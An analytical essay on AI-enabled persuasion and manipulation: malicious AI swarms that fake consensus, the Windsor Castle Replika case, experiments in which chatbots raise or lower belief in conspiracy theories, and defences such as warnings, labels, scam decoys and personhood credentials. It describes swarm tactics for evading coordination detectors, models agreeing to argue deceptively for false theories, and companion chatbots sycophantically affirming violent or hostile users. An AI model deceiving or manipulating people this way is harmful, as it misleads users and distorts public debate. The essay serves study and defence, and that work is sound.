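In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that operators could soon combine the reach of a botnet with the patience of a human infiltrator. The 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. They define a malicious AI swarm as AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to responses in real time. A swarm also needs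 little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

The researchers are most concerned about false consensus, the appearance that many independent people agree. Suppose the consultant behind Dee adds eleven more personas to Marta's hospital group. One is a retired paramedic who distrusts politicians, one is a student who swears a lot, and two of them dislike each other. For months they post about parking charges and the cake sale. When the consultant wants the group to back a council candidate, the paramedic suggests it and the student objects. Over the next week, eight of the personas decide to support the candidate, each for a different reason, and Marta thinks she has watched her neighbours make up their minds.

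Because the personas persist, they have a history that makes them look like real members, and memory keeps that history consistent. They all argue for the same conclusion, but they vary their wording to hide their coordination from detectors, many of which look for suspiciously similar activity. The software can also test its arguments. It might stress waiting times in one town's group and the loss of the maternity ward in another's, count the replies, and switch every persona to the argument that got more. The researchers imagine swarms running millions of such tests.

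Several people's opinions are stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose Marta thinks it equally likely that the candidate will or won't protect the hospital, and that each of her neighbours has a 60 percent chance of judging this correctly. One neighbour's support should raise her confidence to 60 percent. Each further independent opinion in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten of them should raise her confidence to about 98 percent. If one consultant writes all ten opinions and would have done so whatever the truth, they should leave her at 50 percent. Marta would still reach 98 percent by sound reasoning if she believed she had heard from ten neighbours.

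The same error can spoil the judgement of a whole group. The average of many people's estimates is often more accurate than an expert's estimate because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel much less if everyone has listened to the same twelve fake personas. Real members may also start repeating the view.

### What the researchers document and what they predict

Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence for several components of a swarm, but don't identify any operation that meets the full definition. Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Chatbots have changed firmly held beliefs in the laboratory. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

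The harms described in the article are all predictions. They include false consensus, mass harassment that looks spontaneous, messages that discourage particular people from voting, and doubts about courts or election officials that make emergency rule seem acceptable. The researchers call these "conditional claims" and expect them mainly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. They also acknowledge that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on established news outlets, which could reduce some of the harm.

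Schroeder, Cha and colleagues were less cautious in their 2025 preprint of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* than in the version published in *Science*. In the preprint, they wrote that swarms might create the illusion of majority agreement "within days" and called for an observatory backed by the United Nations. The *Science* version omits both.

Their argument depends partly on why the Russian campaign of 2016 achieved so little. They attribute its limits to human labour, which was expensive and slow to learn from its mistakes, and expect AI to remove those limits. (They also write that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, which is not quite what Eady and colleagues found. That group accounted for 70 percent of exposures, and may have seen only a small part of the content.)

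The 2016 data suggest other limits that AI would not remove. The Russian posts went mostly to committed partisans and competed with about 35 times as many posts from news media and politicians. Cheaper writing does not create more attention, as researchers who stress reach over persuasiveness have also argued. Even conventional campaigns with real supporters and large budgets have very small effects. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements on immigration and gay and transgender rights had almost no effect on policy preferences.

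Constant testing may also achieve less than Schroeder and colleagues fear. A swarm can measure replies and shares within minutes, but not whether anyone has changed their mind. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. A swarm that optimises for replies might therefore become very good at starting arguments without winning any more votes.

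The laboratory evidence is also indirect. Schroeder and colleagues support the claim that chatbots can shift firmly held beliefs by citing the study in which a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. That chatbot gave people evidence in a private conversation, so the study doesn't show that a crowd of bots can sway someone by appearing to agree with one another.

These objections are stronger against swarms that post to the general public than against those in small groups like Marta's, where twelve active members could account for most of the conversation and no national news outlet is competing for attention. A council candidate may also need only a few hundred votes. Nobody has yet measured what a dozen personas that build trust slowly can do in such a group, and the ethical obstacles to testing this are even greater than they were on Reddit.

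### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, but they don't expect any defence to stop every swarm. The table lists their main proposals and the biggest difficulty with each. They acknowledge most of these difficulties.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous detection | Platforms scan live activity for unusual coordination, and outsiders audit the results | Real grassroots campaigns are coordinated too, and swarms can learn to imitate them |
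| "AI shields" | Users can choose to label, hide or demote posts that probably come from a swarm | A swarm could file false reports against its opponents |
| Simulated swarms | Researchers release AI agents into an artificial social network to test detectors | Real operators may use tactics that nobody has simulated |
| Defensive agents | Clearly labelled AI accounts answer manipulation once someone has verified it | A government could use them to promote itself or suppress dissent |
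| Stronger proof of identity | Users prove that they are human but can still post anonymously | Many people lack identity documents, and operators can hijack verified accounts |
| AI Influence Observatory | Universities, charities and international bodies pool evidence and publish verified incidents | It relies on regulators and platforms to act on its findings |
| Removing the profit | Platforms pay nothing for swarm content and ignore fake engagement in their rankings | Platforms themselves earn money from engagement, including the fake kind |

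They also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated deception, provide a way to correct mistakes, and give independent researchers access to data. AI developers would run standard tests of persuasiveness on their most advanced models. Because platforms may not cooperate voluntarily, the researchers suggest that advertising markets and app stores could exclude those that don't comply.

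Detecting coordination has a clear advantage over fact-checking because nobody has to decide which political claims are true, only whether supposedly separate people are acting as one. But the history of Botometer suggests caution about acting on coordination scores automatically. For example, campaigners against a hospital closure may coordinate their posts on the evening of a council vote, and a platform that suspended them for it would silence the people it meant to protect.

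Coordination detectors would also do little about a single persona like Dee, who has no need to act in step with other accounts. Stronger proof of identity could help more, because Marta might notice that her friend had never shown she was a real person. The FBI recommends that platforms consider checking that a human created and operates each account, much as banks check their customers. This could deter an operator who needs thousands of accounts, but one who needs only a few could pay real people to verify them and then use a chatbot to write the messages.

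## Whether chatbots radicalise people

The most serious fear about trusted chatbots is that they could radicalise people, leading them to accept extreme views or violence for a cause. Writers who raise it usually cite Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when he went to Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the number at more than 5,000 and says the chatbot encouraged him "down the radicalisation pathway". The court record supports some of this account, but it also shows that he had formed his plan months before he created the chatbot.

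### The Windsor Castle case

Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow when a police officer met him in a private part of the castle grounds soon after eight that morning. He told the officer he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when ordered to. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. The fullest account is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), which followed six days of psychiatric evidence.

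Chail told a psychiatrist that a family trip to Amritsar in 2018 had made him angry about the 1919 massacre there, under British rule. He said that in early 2021 he had formed the plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the massacre. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, partly to get close to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika just over three weeks later, on 2 December.

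Chail's account of these dates isn't fully reliable. One psychiatrist suspected him of altering his journal to make the plan look older, and Chail later said he had exaggerated how long he had been planning. But the applications, the search and the purchase have dates that don't depend on his memory.

He named the companion Sarai, and within three days he told it he was an assassin. The table lists the exchanges most relevant to the plan, as the judge described them.

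| Date in December 2021 | What Chail wrote | What the chatbot replied |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | He would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
| 13 | Was he mad, delusional or insecure? | It did not think so |
| 17 | He believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | The remarks don't give a reply |
| 22 | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right |
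| 24 | He would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |

The replies contradict each other, and Chail seems to have acted on both kinds. He told one psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big part of his motivation, but he told the police he gave himself up because he remembered the chatbot saying his purpose was to live. A defendant has reasons to say he changed his mind, but Hilliard accepted the explanation. The chatbot may therefore have helped to stop Chail, even though it had also reassured him about his timing.

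The three psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's illness. Two of them, from different sides of that disagreement, commented on the chatbot's influence and had similar views. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought he was lonely, depressed and suicidal, which made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not think Chail had been psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

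The judge found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, meaning he had lost touch with reality. He couldn't say when the psychosis began but thought it was no earlier than September. Chail had described seeing or hearing three men and a woman since childhood, and he came to believe that the chatbot put him in contact with an angel, a belief the judge called delusional. The judge also found that Chail was depressed and autistic. But he said the idea of killing the Queen "was not itself a product of mental illness", because Chail had it before he became psychotic. He therefore held Chail significantly responsible and sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

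Chail knew at least some of the time that he was talking to software. On 18 December he asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and the chatbot answered that it was an AI. The next day it told him that their love was real. Nobody was using Sarai to direct him towards the castle, so this was not chatphishing, but the case shows how a companion chatbot can become part of a violent plan even when no operator intends it.

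### Causing an aim and affirming one

A chatbot causes an aim if the person would not have formed it without the chatbot, and affirms an aim if the person already has it and the chatbot approves of it. Dee, for example, affirms Marta's aim of saving the hospital, which Marta had before they met. On the court's evidence, Sarai did not cause Chail's aim.

Affirmation may still be harmful. Many people have violent thoughts that they never act on, and approval might lead someone to keep a plan they would have dropped, or to carry it out sooner. In Chail's case, the reply of 22 December and the promise of a reunion after death both suggest such an effect. But he had already armed himself when he met Sarai, and nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the app.

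The chatbot may also have mattered because Chail confided in it instead of a person. He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. A friend who heard a plan like his might have argued with him or called the police. By telling a chatbot, he could have the relief of confiding with little risk of either.

Companion chatbots may be more likely to affirm what users say, since the friendlier versions of Kirk and colleagues' chatbot were also more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a minor fault when a user wants praise for a poem, but it could be dangerous when a user asks whether to go ahead with an attack.

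### Lowering and raising belief in conspiracy theories

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot makes people violent. The closest they have come is testing how chatbots affect belief in conspiracy theories, which extremist movements often use to explain who their enemies are. Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, thinks generative AI may eventually do most harm by spreading such theories and setting groups against each other (*The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, 2025).

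The first large experiments were encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to them, while a comparison group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

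In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* said that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected version, which the team released that September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 believers and still shows a fall in belief of about 20 percent. Only the first of the two experiments, with 748 participants after screening, included the two-month follow-up. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

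The method reduced belief in two related studies, which suggests that it works on several kinds of conspiracy theory. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when there was little settled evidence to cite. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested it on theories that have been used to justify violence for centuries.

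Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory, and allowed most versions of the chatbot to lie. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers checked the theories and found that about nine in ten were false.

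| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference. But in the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. The chatbot seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but fewer that it was certainly true.

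Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory but barely less effective at debunking one. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it did promote the theory, it was only 64 percent as effective as the standard version. The remaining persuasive effect probably came from true statements arranged misleadingly, which a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss.

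Unlike every other model, GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in most conversations when researchers asked it to promote them, and refused in others, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions. But that doesn't help much if an operator can choose another model, and three of the four models in that experiment mostly complied.

Corrections worked well. After a chatbot had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and in the first two experiments belief fell to 3 to 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and from a source that admitted the deception, whereas people whom an operator deceives outside a study don't get a debriefing. The researchers were right to debrief participants immediately, but this kept them from measuring how long the false belief would otherwise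 have lasted.

People who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in both directions, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Political views made no clear difference. The result on trust concerns people's general attitude to AI rather than a bond with one chatbot, so it does not confirm the fear about companions.

These experiments are also quite different from Chail's case. Their chatbots made arguments to undecided people, whereas the court recorded few arguments from Sarai, which gave affection and reassurance to someone who had already decided. Costello and colleagues suggest that future work study how existing believers become entrenched.

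### Why a change of belief is not a step to violence

Becoming more confident that the government hid something about the September 11 attacks does not make a person want to hurt anyone. Violence also requires a target, a conviction that harming it is justified, the means, and a willingness to accept the consequences. Most people who believe a conspiracy theory never become convinced that such harm is justified. Hall likewise notes that people produce a great deal of harmful extremist content online, but little terrorism results.

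The 2026 experiments show that a large change in belief can have little effect on what people are willing to do, even when the action is easy. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance, although belief had risen by more than 20 points on its own scale. People may hold back from posting because they worry about looking foolish. The posts were hypothetical, but if a large change in belief hardly affects what people would post, it is a poor guide to whether they would attack someone.

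Violence is also too rare for an ordinary experiment to show whether chatbots increase it. Suppose one in 100,000 believers in some theory would commit violence over it, and a chatbot doubles this rate (both numbers are invented). Researchers who followed 4,000 people with the chatbot and 4,000 without it would very likely see no violence in either group. With a million in each, they would expect about 20 attackers in one group and 10 in the other, and even that difference could be chance. So these experiments can't rule out a serious effect on a few people.

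### Extremists and their chatbots

Hall reported in July 2025 that he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and that Chail's was the only case close to terrorism. He also warned that some models "presented as fun and satirical" will promote terrorism if a user gives them the right prompts, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*. These statements are compatible because someone may build a chatbot to shock or amuse people without intending to recruit them, and it may still agree with a user who takes it seriously.

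He was most concerned about what he called a closed loop, a private conversation between one person and a chatbot that no other human sees. Social bots, by contrast, post where investigators can find them. He wrote that the internet has exposed many susceptible loners, including children, who might be particularly vulnerable to a closed loop.

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, tested how chatbots behave in such conversations. Its researchers wrote prompts that represented different ideologies and phases of radicalisation, and coded the replies. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the results. When a user expressed fear of crime by migrants, Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, advised arming the household. Nomi, a companion chatbot, at first objected to a user's hostility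 to feminism but no longer objected after ten exchanges.

Nomi's behaviour is the more informative of the two about companion chatbots, because people use Nomi for company and its affirmation developed over a conversation. But researchers played the users in ISD's tests, so the results show what the chatbots would write, not whether a real user's views would have hardened or whether he would have found the answer ridiculous.

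Others argue that it is a mistake to look for an extremist behind the chatbot. *You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes how people could radicalise themselves just by chatting, with no recruiter involved. A July 2026 article on the website of GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, goes further and argues that general-purpose chatbots may shape grievances and fixations while working as their developers intended. This fits the Chail case better than the idea of a purpose-built terrorist chatbot does. However, the argument rests on how chatbots work, and there is little evidence so far about their effects on users.

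Most of the evidence on how extremists use AI concerns activities other than radicalising people through chatbots. According to the German broadcaster DW, groups such as Islamic State used AI mainly to make propaganda for several years, and its use to plan attacks rose notably in 2025. The Lowy Institute reports that members of some extremist forums discuss how to get around the restrictions on mainstream chatbots and which alternatives have fewer restrictions.

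*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, 2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, is the most recent count of terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI. It reports at least eleven in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. The study examines whether AI helped people prepare attacks, which is a serious problem but separate from radicalisation, since a person who asks a chatbot for help with an attack already has the aim. The count also has no comparison group. As chatbots become part of ordinary life, more plots will involve them, just as plots involve maps and phones, even if chatbots don't change anyone's views.

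### A simulation without people

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, September 2026) had no human participants, although it appears to measure radicalisation directly. Two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, talked to each other for 30 turns. One played a person, using one of 3,309 profiles based on respondents to an American survey. The researchers instructed the other to make that character's beliefs more extreme.

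In some conversations, the influencer reinforced a belief the character considered important. In others, it promoted one the character considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how much money and time it would give to the belief, how it felt about opponents, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war. Both approaches produced more extreme answers than neutral conversations, and reinforcing an important belief had the larger effect.

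That pattern matches the suspicion that affirming an existing view is easier than creating a new one. But a language model playing a character tends to continue the story so far, so a character who has grown more passionate over 20 turns would give more passionate answers. Seckin and colleagues considered this problem and found that the character's related beliefs also became more extreme, while unimportant ones changed little, but a model keeping the story consistent would produce the same result. The important beliefs were also mostly mild, such as that time outdoors is good for people, and people seem unlikely to fight over beliefs like that.

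The researchers present their results as a warning that other agents could manipulate AI agents that act for people. The study offers only a hypothesis about human radicalisation, which would need to be tested on humans.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a chatbot had radicalised a particular person, investigators would need to establish that the person's aim developed during the conversations and not before them. Chat logs alone wouldn't be enough, because someone may tell a chatbot about a plan long after forming it. Investigators would also need reliably dated searches, purchases, and messages to friends. The Chail case has unusually good records of this kind, and they show that his aim came before the conversations. None of the public cases described here shows an aim that developed during them.

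Even if someone's views become more extreme after they start using a chatbot, that doesn't prove the chatbot was responsible. People whose views are already hardening may look for a chatbot that agrees with them, just as they look for forums and videos. A company could get better evidence by giving a random half of a large group of users a version that is less inclined to agree with them, then counting how often people in each half later express support for violence. The rest would keep the existing version, so nobody would have to use a more dangerous chatbot than before. The counts could still mislead, because people may stop telling a chatbot what they think when it disagrees with them, and expressing support for violence in a chat is very different from carrying out an attack.

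No company appears to have published such a comparison. It could also show how often chatbots talk people out of violence, which court cases and lists of plots can't show. If Chail had remembered Sarai's remark about his purpose a day earlier and gone home, there would probably be no record of it.

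## Tests of warnings, labels and detection

A short warning can remove much of a chatbot's persuasive effect, at least when people read it just before the conversation and know they are talking to software. Marta doesn't know that Dee is software, so she would have no reason to apply the warning. Other protections have similar gaps because they depend on information that chatphishing hides from the target, the platform or the AI company.

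### A warning before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. A comparison group read no warning. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change their opinion.

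In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point score, which combined four opinion questions with a choice of which of two organisations should receive $100. In the other experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, although the margin of error just includes zero. Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. Their opinions changed by 3.5 points less than the comparison group's, which was not detectably different from the effect of warning people only that the chatbot might have an aim.

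Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent, with a margin of error from about 37 to 60 percent. That figure is an average of percentage reductions, and it depends on the weight given to each experiment. The warnings reduced persuasion by an average of 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which would suggest a reduction closer to a quarter. But some of the measured change was probably the usual drift from strong answers to milder ones, which a warning can't prevent, so the warnings may have blocked a larger share of the real persuasion than these percentages.

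The trial doesn't show whether warned people also became less open to accurate arguments. Their trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance, but someone can trust AI in general and still dismiss a true claim from a particular chatbot. In the housing experiment, the chatbot used either facts or emotional appeals, and the researchers found no clear sign that the warning's effect varied between any of their comparisons. If the warning weakens factual arguments as much as emotional ones, it makes people more sceptical without helping them tell good arguments from bad ones. That would be a real drawback, because conversations with chatbots have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

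The result is also somewhat at odds with that of DiGiuseppe and Robison, whose general notice about bias in AI had no detectable effect. The wording may explain the discrepancy, since participants in the newer trial read that someone might have told the chatbot to manipulate them.

Marta would have to read such a warning before she met Dee, remember it for six weeks and apply it to someone she thinks is a retired cook. The trial measured opinions straight after one conversation, so it doesn't show whether a warning's effect lasts that long. A warning that some friendly strangers online are chatbots might be more useful, since nearly everyone in the WhatsApp experiment picked out the chatbot once they knew there was one.

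### Why a label may do less

Lawmakers have often favoured a simpler notice, a label saying that content is AI-made. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans, who each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

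On average, support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100. About 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions changed almost exactly as much as those of people who saw no label, with a difference of 0.1 points and a margin of error of about 1.8. Support rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, or 1.8 points less when the researchers left out people who hadn't believed the labels. Both differences could be due to chance, though a small penalty for AI authorship is possible. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more impressive than a real one would be.

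Some other studies have found a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but didn't change people's view of the advice or their intention to use it. The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed, and a reader can rate an argument as weak because a machine wrote it but still move towards its conclusion.

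Labels and warnings probably had different effects because a label identifies only the author, whereas a warning describes a possible motive. Psychologists have long argued that people resist persuasion more when they recognise the intent behind it, and Orchinik and Rand based their warning on that theory. The label "AI-made" gives less reason for suspicion, since many people use chatbots to look things up. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The labelled texts were single messages, while the warnings were several sentences long and came before conversations. A trial that tested both notices before the same conversation would show how much the motive matters. Knowing the motive is still far from complete protection, since voters in the election experiments knew that the chatbots were meant to persuade them and changed their views anyway.

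A label might do much more against a false friend than these results suggest. Gallegos and colleagues think their messages persuaded people because they were logical and full of evidence, which readers find credible regardless of author, and they expect a larger penalty for text that sounds more human. If Marta learned that software had written Dee's messages, the argument about the number of hospital beds would still hold, but Dee's story about her mother's last months on the ward would be worthless. Dee's operator therefore has a strong reason not to add a label, and somebody else would have to detect the chatbot before it could be labelled.

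### Patterns across a conversation

After commercial filters missed their artificial romance-baiting chats, Gressel and colleagues proposed detectors that examine a whole conversation. Researchers need complete records of real scams to build these detectors. Few such records exist, and collecting them by hand can take weeks per scammer.

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that collects these records by having a language model play the victim. The team, at the University of California San Diego, created 37 personas with jobs, families, hobbies and AI-generated selfies, and gave them accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The personas never contacted anyone first. When a stranger wrote, a researcher decided whether the message looked like a scam. If it did, the model replied as a lonely, trusting person who was new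 to digital payments.

If the scammer proposed a payment, the persona showed interest but made excuses, such as a forgotten password, so that the scammer would offer another account. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can investigate or close those accounts. The researchers also told the model to refuse gift cards, which are harder to trace.

Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted the personas, and Chatterbox talked with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest had 487 messages over 46 days. At the busiest time, the language model cost about $2 a day.

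The researchers found that the conversations followed a fairly regular sequence. In 63 percent of them, the scammer asked to move to another app, typically within the first two dozen messages. Scammers who mentioned cryptocurrency addresses or payment services usually did so after 70 or more messages. A language model used to analyze the complete transcripts detected expressions of liking in 96 percent of them and claims of common ground or shared identity in 79 percent. Only 7 percent contained the urgency or scarcity that people learn to look for in phishing emails.

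Many real friendships also begin with warmth, common ground and a move to a private app. Spokoyny and colleagues classified conversations that they already believed to be scams, so their results don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag a real friend. A request for money makes a scam easier to tell from a friendship, but by then the target may already trust the scammer.

The change of app also hides the pattern from both companies. The social network has access only to the opening messages, and WhatsApp encrypts messages so it can't read the rest. But the target's phone may hold the whole conversation. Spokoyny and colleagues suggest using their data to train detectors that run on the user's device, which would also mean that private messages don't have to be sent to a company.

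Account records could provide an earlier clue. The scammers' accounts had a median age of 60 days and 18 followers, but followed about 300 other accounts. Many genuine new users have similar accounts, so this pattern is a better reason for a platform to review an account than to suspend it.

Researchers have built decoys for other frauds too. *Anansi* (2026) describes one that answers job scammers by text message, WhatsApp and Telegram, and *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates one that has exchanged emails with real scammers. People supervise the language model in both systems.

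A decoy like Chatterbox is itself a chatbot that wins a stranger's trust under a false identity. The university's ethics board approved the deception and waived consent. To protect anyone who made contact innocently, a researcher had to approve the first ten interactions in each conversation, and the system never wrote again to someone who had stopped replying. Many of the scammers may be trafficked workers, and the team deliberately did not try to identify any of them.

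The deployment is also some of the best evidence that a chatbot can keep up a persona for weeks with people who are alert to fakes. In most conversations, the scammer tested whether the persona was genuine, and in a fifth of conversations, the scammer asked for a selfie. Some conversations may have ended because the scammer saw through the persona. Human supervisors helped, so the results don't show how long the chatbot would have lasted alone.

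Decoys work best against fraud, because a fraudster eventually has to reveal where to send the money. They could also help against the consultant behind Dee. If decoys joined both sides of the hospital dispute, the consultant's software might befriend them under two names and give them opposite advice. Comparing the conversations could expose the operation, although each one would look harmless alone.

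### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could also ask for proof that a real person is behind an account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed tools that would provide this proof while protecting people's privacy. A later paper with the same main title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes a system with three parties: the user, an issuer and a service provider such as a social network.

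In a typical design, the issuer checks once that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris. The applicant's phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer digitally signs it without seeing it. When the person opens an account somewhere, the phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the phone holds a validly signed secret without revealing the secret or the person's name.

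The phone also sends a tag, t = f(s, site), which it calculates from the secret s and the site's name using a function that is practically impossible to reverse. A person's tag is always the same on a given site, so the site can refuse to open a second account for them. Each site receives a different tag, so companies can't use the tags to match their records.

Such credentials would mainly stop one operator from running thousands of accounts. They would also make it easier to limit how many strangers each person can message, because an operator who reached the limit couldn't simply open another account. But, as with the account checks the FBI recommends, a real person could pass the check and then let a chatbot write all the messages. Marta would have even less reason to doubt Dee if the site marked the account as a verified human.

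One privacy objection to these credentials is that people can't replace their irises if the issuer's scans leak. The issuer also knows who has applied for a credential, even if it can't see where they use it. If most sites demanded credentials, a government that controlled the issuer could shut a critic out of public debate by withdrawing their credential. A site can also link everything a person writes there, because the tag never changes.

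Credentials would also exclude people who lack identity documents or a suitable phone, or who refuse to have their eyes scanned. Adding issuers with looser requirements would let more of these people in, but also make it easier for one person to collect several credentials.

People could also rent out their credentials. If each one rented for, say, $20 a month, a fraudster who hopes to take someone's savings would barely notice the cost. A consultant who wanted 4,000 personas would pay $80,000 a month, which is a lot to spend on a council election. Credentials might therefore restrict political swarms much more than fraud. Scam compounds might not have to pay at all, since they could force trafficked workers to hand over their credentials.

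A survey experiment can't settle whether this would work, because the effect depends on how many sites demand credentials and how operators respond.

### Rules and tests at AI companies

AI companies can directly stop operators who use their models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, as the company's main ways of dealing with persuasion. The consultant behind Dee could be breaking these rules even if everything Dee wrote about the hospital were true. But OpenAI would have to recognise the campaign from weeks of friendly chat, and a consultant it banned could switch to an open-source model.

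Companies can also test how well a model manipulates people before they release it. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe dangers, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on the persuasion scale.

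Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions.

The decision is easy to understand by that standard. Spokoyny and colleagues cite an estimate that romance-baiting took $75 billion from victims between 2020 and 2024, which is below OpenAI's threshold, and people did most of the scamming. But requiring harm to be immediate or irremediable will tend to exclude chatphishing however large it becomes, because its effects build up slowly across many people.

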